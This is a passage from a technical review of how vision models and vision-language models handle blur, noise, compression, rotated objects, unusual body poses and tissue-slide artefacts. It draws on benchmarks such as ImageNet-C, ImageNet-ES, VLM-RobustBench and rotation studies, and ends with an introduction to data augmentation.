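The camera's software then reduces noise and corrects the colours for the lighting. Noise reduction can smooth away fine texture such as fur, and a wrong colour correction can turn a white coat yellow. Baek, Park and colleagues point out in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) that the sensor's original signal limits what this processing can achieve.

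Saving the picture as a JPEG discards fine detail within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. Strong compression makes the block borders visible and leaves ripples beside sharp edges. Finally, software resizes the picture to suit the model. Shrinking it merges neighbouring pixels, so small objects can disappear. Enlarging it adds pixels with values estimated from those around them, which is called interpolation.

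### What happens to edges and textures

Many filters in a network's early layers respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. A simple one subtracts the brightness of each pixel from that of the pixel to its right. Where a dark coat with a brightness of 20 meets a pale wall with a brightness of 220, the filter outputs 200. If blur spreads this edge evenly over ten pixels, it outputs 20 ten times instead.

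Noise creates differences in brightness where there should be none. If the brightness of each pixel on the wall varies independently with a standard deviation of 20, the filter's outputs there have a standard deviation of 20 × √2, or about 28. In a blurred and noisy picture, the filter therefore responds less to the edge of the coat than to the random variation on the bare wall. Real filters cover more pixels and average out some of the noise, so noise affects them less than this one.

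Blur removes fine texture before large outlines. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites Geirhos and colleagues, who found that networks rely heavily on texture and are therefore particularly sensitive to blur. Darkening is usually less harmful because halving the brightness halves the differences between pixels but leaves each edge in place, and a network can often compensate for such a uniform change.

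### ImageNet-C and its corruption error

Most later tests of imaging artefacts follow a method that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used software to imitate 15 kinds of corruption in ImageNet's validation pictures, including sensor noise, an unfocused lens, frost on the glass and JPEG compression. Each kind has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of the collection. Together these form ImageNet-C, which they used to test networks trained only on clean pictures.

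Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network's errors with those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. For one kind of corruption, the corruption error is

CE = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅),

where *E*₁ to *E*₅ are the network's error rates at the five levels and *A*₁ to *A*₅ are AlexNet's. The average over all 15 kinds is the mean corruption error.

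ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, so it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. Its corruption error was lowest for changes in brightness (57%) and highest for glass blur (89%), which imitates a view through frosted glass.

ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on clean pictures, 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. To separate this advantage from resistance to corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error rate from every term. If, for example, one kind of corruption raised AlexNet's average error rate to 80% and ResNet-50's to 61%, the corruption error would be 61/80, or 76%. But the increase would be 36.5 points for AlexNet and 37.1 for ResNet-50, giving a relative corruption error of 102%. In this example, ResNet-50 does better on corrupted pictures only because it started with a lower error rate on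 clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich's actual results were similar, with hardly any improvement in relative corruption error from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

Newer models do much better on ImageNet-C, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that this may be because the models were trained on web images, which already include blurred, noisy and compressed ones. The researchers therefore devised six highly artificial alterations, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles that each show something else. Accuracy on these varied much more between models, and the best models matched or outperformed the best of 19 human participants.

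A model's familiarity with an artefact matters for predicting how it will handle a new trait, but it matters less to a hospital or carmaker that wants to know whether blur causes errors. For them, a model that has learned to cope with blur is just as useful as one that never needed to learn.

### Pictures taken with real camera settings

Software usually adds one corruption at a time to a well-exposed picture, whereas changing one setting on a camera alters several properties of the image together. To test the difference, Baek and colleagues displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them while varying the ISO, shutter speed, aperture and room lighting. They collected 202,000 photographs, called ImageNet-ES.

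The test part contains 1,000 of the pictures, each photographed with 27 combinations of manual settings and with automatic exposure, with the ceiling lamps on and off. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| | Original files | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
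| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

EfficientNet-B0, a small network with 5 million parameters, did better with the best setting than OpenCLIP-h did with automatic exposure. OpenCLIP-h has more than 100 times as many parameters and was trained on about two billion web images. Baek and colleagues chose the best setting after seeing the results, so this column is closer to an upper limit than to what a camera would achieve on its own.

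Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that look good to people, and these are not always the easiest for a network to recognise. Some photographs taken with the settings that worked best for the networks looked washed out, and people could see more in some of the photographs that the networks mostly got wrong. But a glowing screen is an unusual subject for automatic exposure, so ResNet-50's 32.2% should not be taken as typical of ordinary scenes.

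Accuracy on simulated corruptions did not reliably predict accuracy with a real camera. When Baek and colleagues added strong digital alterations to a ResNet-50's training pictures, its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C, which simulates corruptions, but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on ImageNet-ES, which uses a real camera.

ImageNet-ES mainly tests exposure and noise, because its images are photographs of flat, still pictures on a screen. A slow shutter could not smear a moving object, and a wide aperture could not blur the background while keeping the subject sharp. Baek and colleagues also note that a screen gives off light, unlike most objects, and recommend using printed photographs or real objects. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, which uses printed pictures and six kinds of lighting.

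Keeping one good setting would not solve the problem either, because switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by up to 18.2 points with the same manual settings. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) therefore proposes adjusting the settings to each scene.

### VLM-RobustBench

VLM-RobustBench is the broadest of these tests for vision-language models, and the source of the earlier examples of darkening and glass blur. Saxena and colleagues used 49 alterations. They applied 42 at three levels of severity and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, in only one form, for a total of 133 settings.

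They tested 11 open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Their main averages leave out two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models answered 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which require more specialist knowledge and reasoning.

Most alterations did little harm. On MMBench, only 5 to 13 of the 133 settings, depending on the model, cost it more than a tenth of its original accuracy. The table gives the average drop for two families on MMBench, in percentage points:

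| | Qwen3-VL, mild | Qwen3-VL, severe | InternVL3.5, mild | InternVL3.5, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Even severe JPEG compression had almost no effect, but severe enlargement caused Molmo2-8B's 34-point drop mentioned earlier. Saxena and colleagues suspect that enlargement and warping disturb the small patches that these models divide a picture into, while noise and compression leave the layout within each patch intact.

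This may explain the harm from warping, but the effect of enlargement remains puzzling, because making a picture six times as large removes nothing from it. Shrinking a picture to 15% of its original size does remove detail, yet it lowered the four families' scores by only 5 to 10 points on average. Patch statistics may be the cause, but so might a more ordinary problem, such as a later step that cropped the enlarged picture and removed most of the scene. Developers should check how their own software resizes pictures before they apply the 34-point figure to it.

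Mild glass blur did more harm than severe glass blur. Glass blur swaps nearby pixels, which makes edges jagged, and then smooths the result. The severity setting in VLM-RobustBench controls the smoothing, so the severe form may smooth away some of the jaggedness.

Other alterations also did less harm at a higher severity. Saxena and colleagues found at least one such reversal in 30% of the combinations of model and alteration on MMBench and in 56% on MMMU-Pro. Many of the MMMU-Pro reversals could be due to chance. Mild alterations changed about 2.2% of answers on that benchmark from right to wrong and 1.7% from wrong to right. Across 532 questions, these rates give a margin of error of about 1.7 points for a single drop in accuracy, which is larger than many of the drops.

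Turning the picture upside down lowered scores on MMBench by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 severe alterations caused. Inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points, and mirroring the picture from left to right lowered them by 6.9. But Saxena and colleagues kept the questions and correct answers the same. Mirroring changes the true answer to a question about which object is on the left, and inverting the colours changes the true answer to a question about what colour a car is. A model that describes the altered picture correctly is then marked wrong. Some of the lost points therefore don't show that the alteration disrupted recognition.

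### How much of the picture's value is lost

The earlier calculation for Molmo2-8B, which gave a loss of about 70%, used two measures from VLM-RobustBench. Saxena and colleagues call what the picture adds the visual gain,

VG = accuracy with clean pictures − accuracy without pictures,

and express the damage as a share of it, which they call the relative corruption error:

RCE = (accuracy drop / VG) × 100%.

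This is a different measure from the relative corruption error in ImageNet-C, which compares a network with AlexNet.

Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean pictures and 42.0% without any, a visual gain of 48.2 points. Severe enlargement lowered its accuracy by 30.2 points, to 60.0%. The relative corruption error, which is the share of the visual gain lost, is therefore 30.2 / 48.2, or 63%.

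If altering a picture loses 100% of the visual gain, the altered picture is no more useful than no picture. Qwen3-VL-4B lost more than 100% on MMMU-Pro, where severe warping lowered its score by 7.4 points and its visual gain was only 7.1. The 0.3-point difference amounts to one or two questions, so it is weak evidence that the warped pictures were worse than none. When the visual gain is small, a few chance answers can change this percentage considerably.

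A small accuracy drop can also mean that a model makes little use of the picture. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three open models with increasingly blurred pictures. The strongest blur lowered accuracy by 12.4 points for LLaVA-7B and 28.4 points for Qwen-7B. However, LLaVA-7B also kept more of its original answers after the detail had gone, so its smaller drop does not prove that it has better vision.

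Reasoning before answering did not protect the two Qwen models that Saxena and colleagues tested separately. With clean pictures, the larger one answered 50.0% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 35.2% for the version that answers directly. But its largest drop was 23.1 points, compared with 9.0 for the direct version. Its score could fall further because longer reasoning helps only if the model has read the picture correctly.

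### Evidence on the leading closed models

Saxena and colleagues did not test the leading closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The evidence on those models comes from smaller tests on other tasks, where blur appeared to be a greater problem than compression.

*Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) tested whether Google's Gemini-3-Flash could work out how to use household devices. Strong blur reduced its success rate from 55.0% to 38.5%, while heavy JPEG compression reduced it only to 51.1%. Compression did more harm in font identification, which depends on finer detail. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash, the most accurate model on clean pictures at 66.7%, lost 17.3 points with blur and 10.2 with compression. The open Qwen3-VL-8B, which started lower, stayed between 46% and 53% in all conditions. OpenAI's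 GPT-5.2 improved from 53.5% to 61.8% with mild compression, possibly because compression smoothed away distracting detail.

Context can make up for some of the lost detail. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on describing scientific figures. Noise made almost no difference, and low contrast lowered quality scores by 4–7 points. Blurring only parts of a figure that a reader could infer from the rest lowered scores by 1–3 points, while blurring parts that nobody could infer lowered the best models' scores by about 8–10 points.

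The most recent comparison, *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026), asked 27 open and six closed models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to predict how much accuracy they would lose as pictures got worse. It also used the average loss of the open models as a simpler forecast. For blur, compression, noise and occlusion, the predictions of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were 2 and 3 points further from the truth than this average, compared with 15 points for the open models' own predictions. A user would therefore have got a better estimate from the open models' average loss than from asking either of these closed models.

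These results suggest that closed models are probably not immune to imaging artefacts. It is unclear whether enlargement and warping harm closed models as much as they harm the models in VLM-RobustBench, because the figures for the newer closed models cover other alterations.

### Focus errors, folds and bubbles on tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue on glass slides. Many laboratories now scan the slides at high magnification, and software can search the scans for tumour cells. At this magnification, only a very thin layer is in focus. *Preparing data for pathological artificial intelligence with clinical-grade performance* (2022) explains that uneven tissue can lie partly outside this layer, and that a fast scanner cannot refocus for every spot. A scan can therefore be blurred in a few places, and software may mistake blurred normal tissue for a tumour.

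*Whole-Slide Image Focus Quality* (2019) found that a system for detecting breast cancer that has spread performed consistently worse as the focus got worse. The researchers also built ConvFocus, a network that grades focus across a slide. They trained it largely on artificially blurred images and compared its grades with those of pathologists for 514 regions of real scans. These regions were made up of 37,700 squares, each 35 micrometres wide, with a total area of about 46 square millimetres. Checking whole slides by eye in this much detail would be impractical, so an operator can easily miss a small blurred area.

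A slice of tissue can fold when a technician places it on the glass, and air bubbles can get trapped under the cover. A fold is thicker than the surrounding tissue, so it has a different colour intensity, and it also hides cells. *Preparing data for pathological artificial intelligence* cites an experiment in which leaving out the folded regions improved the AUROC by 5%. This improvement applies only to the remaining tissue, and a tumour under a fold would still go unexamined.

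Folds and bubbles on a tissue slide are part of the scene, like a pacemaker on an X-ray, and not imaging artefacts. *Tissue Artifact Segmentation and Severity Analysis for Automated Diagnosis* (2024) notes that a second scan can correct poor focus, but that a fold or bubble will appear again unless a technician prepares a new slide.

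## Unusual orientation and body posture

A sharp, well-lit photograph of an uncovered object can still cause errors if the object lies on its side. Three different changes can produce an unfamiliar arrangement of parts:

- Flat rotation turns the whole picture, for example when a photographer holds a phone sideways. Every pixel moves, but no part of the object disappears.
- Rotation in depth turns a rigid object relative to the camera. A bus that tips towards the camera shows its roof and hides its wheels.
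- Rearrangement moves the parts of a jointed body relative to each other. A crouching person's knees are next to their chest instead of far below it.

### Why turns are harder than shifts

When a cat moves 50 pixels to the right, the features a convolutional network computes for it move too, but their average over all positions hardly changes, so the score for "cat" hardly changes either. This tolerance is imperfect, because most networks thin out the grid of positions between layers, and a one-pixel shift can alter which values remain. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* that transformers have no built-in tolerance even for shifts and have to learn it from the training images.

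Neither design has a built-in tolerance for rotation. The simple filter described earlier, which compares each pixel with its right-hand neighbour, responds strongly to the vertical edge between a dark coat and a pale wall. Rotating the picture by 90° makes the edge horizontal, so each pixel along it has the same brightness as its right-hand neighbour and the filter outputs 0. Another filter may respond to horizontal edges, but later layers weight its output differently.

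Rotating an image also changes its embedding. Qiu and colleagues compared embeddings of printed and handwritten characters before and after rotating them in the image plane. In all four networks they examined, the embeddings stayed highly similar up to about 30° and were less similar at larger angles, though similarity did not fall steadily for every script.

Engineers can build networks whose features rotate with the image. *Which Way Is Up?* (Shi and Gong, 2026) mentions object detection in aerial photographs as one use. This design helps with rotation within the image plane, but it does not enable a network to predict what the roof of a bus looks like from a picture of its side. It is also of limited help with a bent knee, because the shin rotates while the thigh stays in place.

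### How few orientations ordinary photographs cover

An object's orientation relative to the camera consists of the direction of its vertical axis and its turn about that axis. The possible directions of the axis form a sphere. On a sphere of radius 1, with an area of 4π, the directions within an angle θ of upright form a cap with an area of 2π(1 − cos θ). The cap's share of the sphere is therefore

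(1 − cos θ) / 2.

If a training set shows objects from every side, but with the axis tilted by at most 15°, it covers (1 − cos 15°) / 2, or about 1.7%, of all orientations. The share rises to 6.7% for tilts of up to 30° and to 14.6% for tilts of up to 45°.

A network may recognise a bus at a greater tilt than it saw in training, so these shares are not error rates. They also count all orientations equally, although buses are nearly always upright. A car's camera may rarely encounter the other 98% of orientations, except just after a crash. But a drone's camera pointing straight down views every upright bus from above, 90° from the angle of an ordinary photograph.

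### Thirty objects in random poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used computer graphics to explore orientations that photographers seldom capture. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. The convolutional network Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83.2% of the pictures rendered from familiar views. They then placed each object in random poses against a plain background. For the median object, the network labelled only 3.09% of these pictures correctly.

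Rotation alone did not cause all of these errors. Each random pose also had a random position and distance, so some objects were very small in the picture and others too close to fit in it. To separate the causes, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network had recognised and changed one thing at a time. The median error rates were:

| Change | Pictures misclassified |
|---|---|
| Sideways movement | 42% |
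| Up or down movement | 49% |
| Turn about the vertical axis | 69% |
| Sideways tilt (roll) | 81% |
| Forward or backward tilt (pitch) | 83% |
| Distance | 81% |

Changing the distance harmed recognition as much as tilting the object. Turning the object about its vertical axis did less harm, which fits the coverage calculation, since ordinary photographs show vehicles from many sides but rarely show them tilted.

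A tilt of only 8° was typically enough to cause an error. But the starting poses came from the random pictures, so many were probably already at the edge of what the network could recognise. The result does not mean that an upright bus becomes unrecognisable when it leans by 8°.

Alcorn and colleagues also took poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence and tested other networks on them. ResNet-50 got 99.4% of them wrong, though a similar network would probably fail on nearly all random poses anyway. YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different collection of images, failed on 75.5%.

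Training on unusual poses helped mainly with the 3D models used in training. It lowered AlexNet's error rate from 99.7% to 6.7% on new poses of the 30 training objects. On seven other objects from the same classes, the error rate fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. With one 3D model per class, the network could learn the details of one particular fire truck without learning how other fire trucks look on their side.

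### What larger networks changed

In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, Abbas and Deny tested newer networks and kept the size of the object fixed, neither of which the earlier study did. They rotated 17 objects about one axis at a time and placed them on two fitting backgrounds and a plain grey one, which gave 27,540 pictures between 11° and 349° from upright. All 38 networks did worse on these than on pictures within 10° of upright, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and by 29.5 on average.

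The network with the smallest drop, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, had 480 million parameters and was trained on 300 million images, including rotated copies. A smaller network trained by the same method did only about as well as many networks trained on far fewer images. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion images without rotated copies, did not outperform EfficientNet-L2. Size, data and training method all seem to matter, but this comparison cannot show exactly how much each contributes.

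Most networks recognised objects rotated within the picture plane only slightly better than objects rotated in depth. The best networks did better when the background rotated with the object, while most weaker ones did better when the background stayed upright. Abbas and Deny suggest that the weaker networks used familiar surroundings as a cue, and that the mismatch between a tilted object and an upright background made the better networks less accurate.

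When objects were rotated in depth, accuracy was lowest at 90°, probably because many objects have nearly the same outline at 180° as when upright, while at 90° a long object may point straight at the camera. EfficientNet-L2 handled rotation of the whole picture very well, presumably because its training had included such rotation, but it still made errors when only the object turned.

Combining rotation about all three axes with a change of size lowered accuracy by 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most networks, Abbas and Deny could predict the combined accuracy by multiplying the accuracies for each change alone. For example, a network that recognises 80% of rotated objects and 90% of resized ones would be expected to recognise 72% of objects that are both. Moderate losses from several changes can therefore combine into a large one.

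Accuracy fell less on real photographs. On about 10,000 frames from videos that people filmed while walking around ten kinds of object, average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on more conventional pictures of the same kinds. Four networks did nearly equally well on both sets. But walking around a chair shows its back and sides while it stays upright, so these videos may contain few of the orientations that caused the largest drops in accuracy.

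### People, networks and viewing time

Some of these pictures may be hard for anyone, because a jeep seen from below can look like almost any car. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and models on the same 147 rendered pictures, which showed 51 objects upright and in unusual orientations. Each picture came with two labels to choose from, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

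Twenty-four people took part. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by half a second of flickering coloured squares that interrupted further processing in the brain. Everyone then repeated the test without a time limit and took about two seconds per picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
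| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because an EfficientNet had misidentified them, which puts other networks at a disadvantage. On the pictures that the EfficientNet had recognised, the five image networks averaged 80.0% accuracy, while people without a time limit got nearly all of them right. The selection therefore accounts for only part of the gap between people and networks.

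Google's two Gemini models were the exception, and it is unclear why. They may have learned from more images of rotated objects, or from these same objects, since the 3D models of them were available online. A different prompt lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% on the pictures that had fooled the EfficientNet. Even so, the results are good evidence that not every model of the time failed on unusual orientations.

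At 40 milliseconds, people did about as badly on rotated objects as the image networks. This could suggest that such networks work like the first rapid stage of human vision. Ollikka and colleagues tested the idea by checking whether people and networks failed on the same pictures. They used a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

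Two viewers who each get 70% of the pictures right would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²). If this actually happens on 79% of the pictures, κ is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.5.

The networks' errors agreed significantly more with one another than with the errors of people who saw each image for 40 milliseconds. For example, all five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while most people chose correctly. People, but not the networks, had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade. Similar error rates are therefore poor evidence that people and networks recognise objects by the same mechanism.

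Viewing time matters: people who saw a rotated object for 150 milliseconds did 18.6 points better than those who saw it for 40 milliseconds in an otherwise identical test. The experiment does not show whether the brain used the extra time to collect more evidence or to work longer on the same evidence, because the flickering squares removed the picture and interrupted its processing at the same moment. Eye movements probably start too late to explain the improvement by 150 milliseconds.

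The improvement from 88.4% to 98.9% without a time limit is harder to interpret, because people had already seen the pictures once and the two labels were now on the screen beside the object. Ollikka and colleagues expect that the earlier viewing made little difference, but seeing the labels may have helped people reconsider their first impression.

### What newer vision-language models can do

A model can recognise a sideways dog without being able to tell which way the picture has turned. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, tested the second ability. They turned photographs anticlockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and asked models to choose the angle. On 50 photographs, the percentages of correct answers were:

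| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |

GPT-5's scores for the two sideways positions average 50%, which is what a model would get if it recognised that a picture was sideways but guessed the direction. Guessing cannot be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5 distinguished the two directions better when Niu and colleagues offered only those two answers.

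Niu and colleagues improved GPT-4o's estimates of how far a picture had been rotated by giving it four copies of each picture, turned by known amounts. They subtracted the added angle from each answer and took the most common result. Accuracy for pictures rotated 270° rose from 21% to 86%. The method needs four answers per picture and works only when the possible angles are known in advance.

Recognising the content of a rotated picture seems to be much easier. Qiu and colleagues showed models an upright picture together with a rotated one and asked them to identify the main object from seven options. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right for every photograph, and for 94.5% and 97.5% of sketches, respectively. The test is lenient, however, because a model could identify the object from the upright copy alone.

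GPT-5.2 also had to judge whether rotating one picture could produce another, which requires comparing them. It answered 99.5% of these questions correctly for photographs, 92.3% for sketches and 75.6% for handwritten characters from 50 scripts, where guessing would give 50%. Familiar content probably helps, since a model that recognises two pictures of the same elephant has less need to compare their shapes. Some errors depend on how users ask. For Malayalam characters, adding two worked examples raised the share of true matches that GPT-5.2 found from 34% to 85%.

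*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested rotation in depth using photographs of 73 products on a turntable. GPT-5.4 was 97.9% accurate at detecting whether an object had turned, but 53.1% accurate at classifying the turn as small, medium or large. People scored 88.9% on the second task, and guessing would score 33.3%. The model had to compare two views, not name the product, so a model could fail this test and still recognise the product from any side. The products also stayed upright, so the test did not cover objects that had been tipped over.

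Predicting what a picture would show after rotation is a separate ability. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models images of short character strings that form a different readable string when turned upside down. Seven models read at least 89% of the rotated images correctly, but none of the nine correctly predicted more than 6.1% of the rotated readings from the original image alone. The difficulty persisted when the models received the strings as text, so poor vision cannot be the only cause.

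These tests suggest that leading models now name common objects in rotated photographs well, but are unreliable at working out the rotation. The drop on upside-down pictures in VLM-RobustBench could come from trouble with recognising objects or with working out the rotation, because turning a picture can also change the correct answer. For tilts in depth, the most direct evidence is still Gemini 1.5's success in 2024. Repeating that test on current models, with 3D objects that have never been online, would show whether the problem remains.

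### Photographs that arrive sideways

Flat rotation is the only one of the three changes that software can fully reverse, given the angle. Many phones and cameras store an upright photograph sideways and add a tag specifying how to rotate it for display. If a model's software ignores the tag, the model receives the photograph sideways even though a person viewing it sees it upright.

Shi and Gong tested five models that reconstruct a scene in 3D from a set of photographs. The official software of four of them ignores the orientation tag. When three of twelve photographs were turned sideways, all five models estimated the camera positions less accurately. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average drop in score ranged from 0.03 for the most robust model to 0.36 for Depth Anything 3, which scored 0.88 with upright photographs. Depth Anything 3's confidence was only a weak sign of the problem, as it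 was lower for a sideways photograph than for an upright one from the same set in 70% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

The tag can be missing or wrong. In one widely used collection, the original camera files label all 34 sideways photographs as upright. A network can instead determine the orientation from the picture. One that Shi and Gong tested corrected 98% of sideways photographs but also turned 3% of upright ones. If 100 of 10,000 photographs were sideways, the network would leave two of them uncorrected and wrongly turn 297 others, resulting in 299 misoriented photographs instead of 100. At these rates, it reduces the number of misoriented photographs only if more than about 3% are sideways to begin with.

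A network that estimates the direction of gravity was safer because it rotated none of the 407 upright photographs. It corrected 97% of the sideways photographs but only 15% of the upside-down ones.

### People who are lying down

Apart from the surroundings, a standing person in a sideways picture can look almost the same as a lying person in an upright one. Turning a picture until the person in it is upright would therefore be a mistake if the person has fallen. Niu and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a father lying on his back. When the photograph is turned sideways, he seems to be standing, and only the sofa behind him shows that he is lying down.

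Whether lying down is a disruptive trait depends on the task. It is one for a car that has to detect people, because the car must also detect a person lying on the road. A fall alarm, however, uses posture to identify a fall. Training it to give the same answer however the image is rotated would remove the difference it has to detect.

The shape of the body in the picture also changes. A standing person might fit a box 170 centimetres high and 50 wide, while the same person lying across the camera's view would fit one 50 high and 170 wide. If the two boxes have the same centre, they share 2,500 square centimetres out of a combined 14,500, or 17%. Some detectors start from preset boxes and adjust them, so a tall preset would be a poor start for a person lying on the floor. A wide preset would fit, but the detector must have learned from enough examples that a wide box can contain a person.

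If a person who has fallen lies with their feet towards the camera, the bounding box may be nearly square, the shoes look large and the head may be out of sight. Furniture may hide the rest of the body. A fall can therefore combine rotation in depth, rearranged body parts and occlusion. Buses and fire trucks keep their shape, so the results for them do not give a usable error rate for falls.

Falls are also rare and hard to film, so developers may ask volunteers to act them out. If the volunteers always fall onto a mat, the system can come to rely on the mat to identify a fall. A test should therefore include real homes, people resting on a sofa or exercising on the floor, and cameras mounted at the height planned for actual use.

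### Finding the joints of an unusual pose

A pose estimator marks the positions of joints such as shoulders, elbows and knees. Many estimators first detect the person, crop the picture around them, and then compute a map for each joint that gives its most likely position. If the detector misses a gymnast in mid-air, the later steps never receive that crop.

Even if each of the eight shoulder, elbow, hip and knee joints could take only three positions, there would be 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations, before counting rotation of the whole body. Some are physically impossible, and a network does not need an example of all the rest, because a bent elbow looks much the same whether the knees are straight or bent. But in yoga and gymnastics, limbs cross, hide each other and appear in places where they rarely appear in the training images. In a handstand the hands are on the floor, and a network trained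 mostly on images with feet there may confuse wrists with ankles.

Researchers often count a joint as correct if the estimate lies within a set distance of the true position, and report the share of correct joints. This average can hide failures on rare poses. Suppose an estimator marks 17 points and gets 95% of them right in ordinary pictures, but swaps both wrists with both ankles in every handstand and gets only 13 right. If one picture in 50 shows a handstand, the average is still 94.6%. A coach who uses the system to analyse handstands would get the wrong wrist and ankle positions every time. Reporting results separately for each kind of pose would reveal the problem.

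A wheelchair's armrests and wheels may cover the user's hips and thighs, so the pose estimator has to infer the hidden joints from the visible ones. If most of its training images showed people standing, it may place the knees too low. Small errors in position can matter, because an exercise programme that calculates the hip angle from three estimated points would get the wrong angle even if each point was close enough to count as correct.

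The fixed list of joints also causes errors when a person has an amputated leg, because an estimator that always outputs two ankles will give a position for one that does not exist. Many estimators give a confidence score for each joint so that software can discard doubtful ones, but this removes the false ankle only if missing joints get low scores, as hidden ones should. Developers can check this only with pictures of people who have had amputations, and annotators need a way to mark a joint as absent.

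## What data augmentation fixes and what it does not

A developer whose system fails on handstands or masked faces could collect more pictures of them, but this is slow, and some cases are hard to photograph. Data augmentation takes less work because software makes altered copies of the training images and keeps their labels. It works best against noise, blur and partial occlusion. Shortcuts and the unseen sides of objects need alterations designed for those problems, which are much harder to make.

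### The objective and its two conditions

Augmentation keeps the training objective described earlier, the lowest average loss over *n* images, but replaces each image with random alterations of it:

(1/*n*) Σ E[ L(*yᵢ*, *f*(*T*(*xᵢ*, α))) ].

Here *T* is the alteration, α is its setting (such as the angle of a rotation), and E is the average over the random choice of α. In practice, the software draws a new α each time it reuses an image in training, so the network rarely gets the same pixels twice.

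Data augmentation helps only if the altered copies resemble the trait the system will meet in use and their labels remain correct. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) proves that if an alteration changes the correct answer but the copy keeps its old label, a network flexible enough to fit every copy will learn the wrong answer. For example, turning a handwritten 6 upside down produces a picture of a 9 labelled "6".

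Altering an image can make its label wrong, depending on the image and the strength of the alteration. A crop that keeps a tenth of the picture will still show grass if the subject is a lawn, but it may lose a spider. Some developers therefore make the label less certain as the alteration gets stronger. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) describes a version that bases part of this adjustment on studies of human vision. This version helped less when training combined several kinds of alteration.

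### What each method does

Flips mirror the picture, and rotations turn it by a random angle. They address an unusual arrangement of parts only when it comes from turning the whole picture. Mirroring is harmless for pictures of cats but wrong for a road sign with an arrow, because it reverses the arrow's direction.

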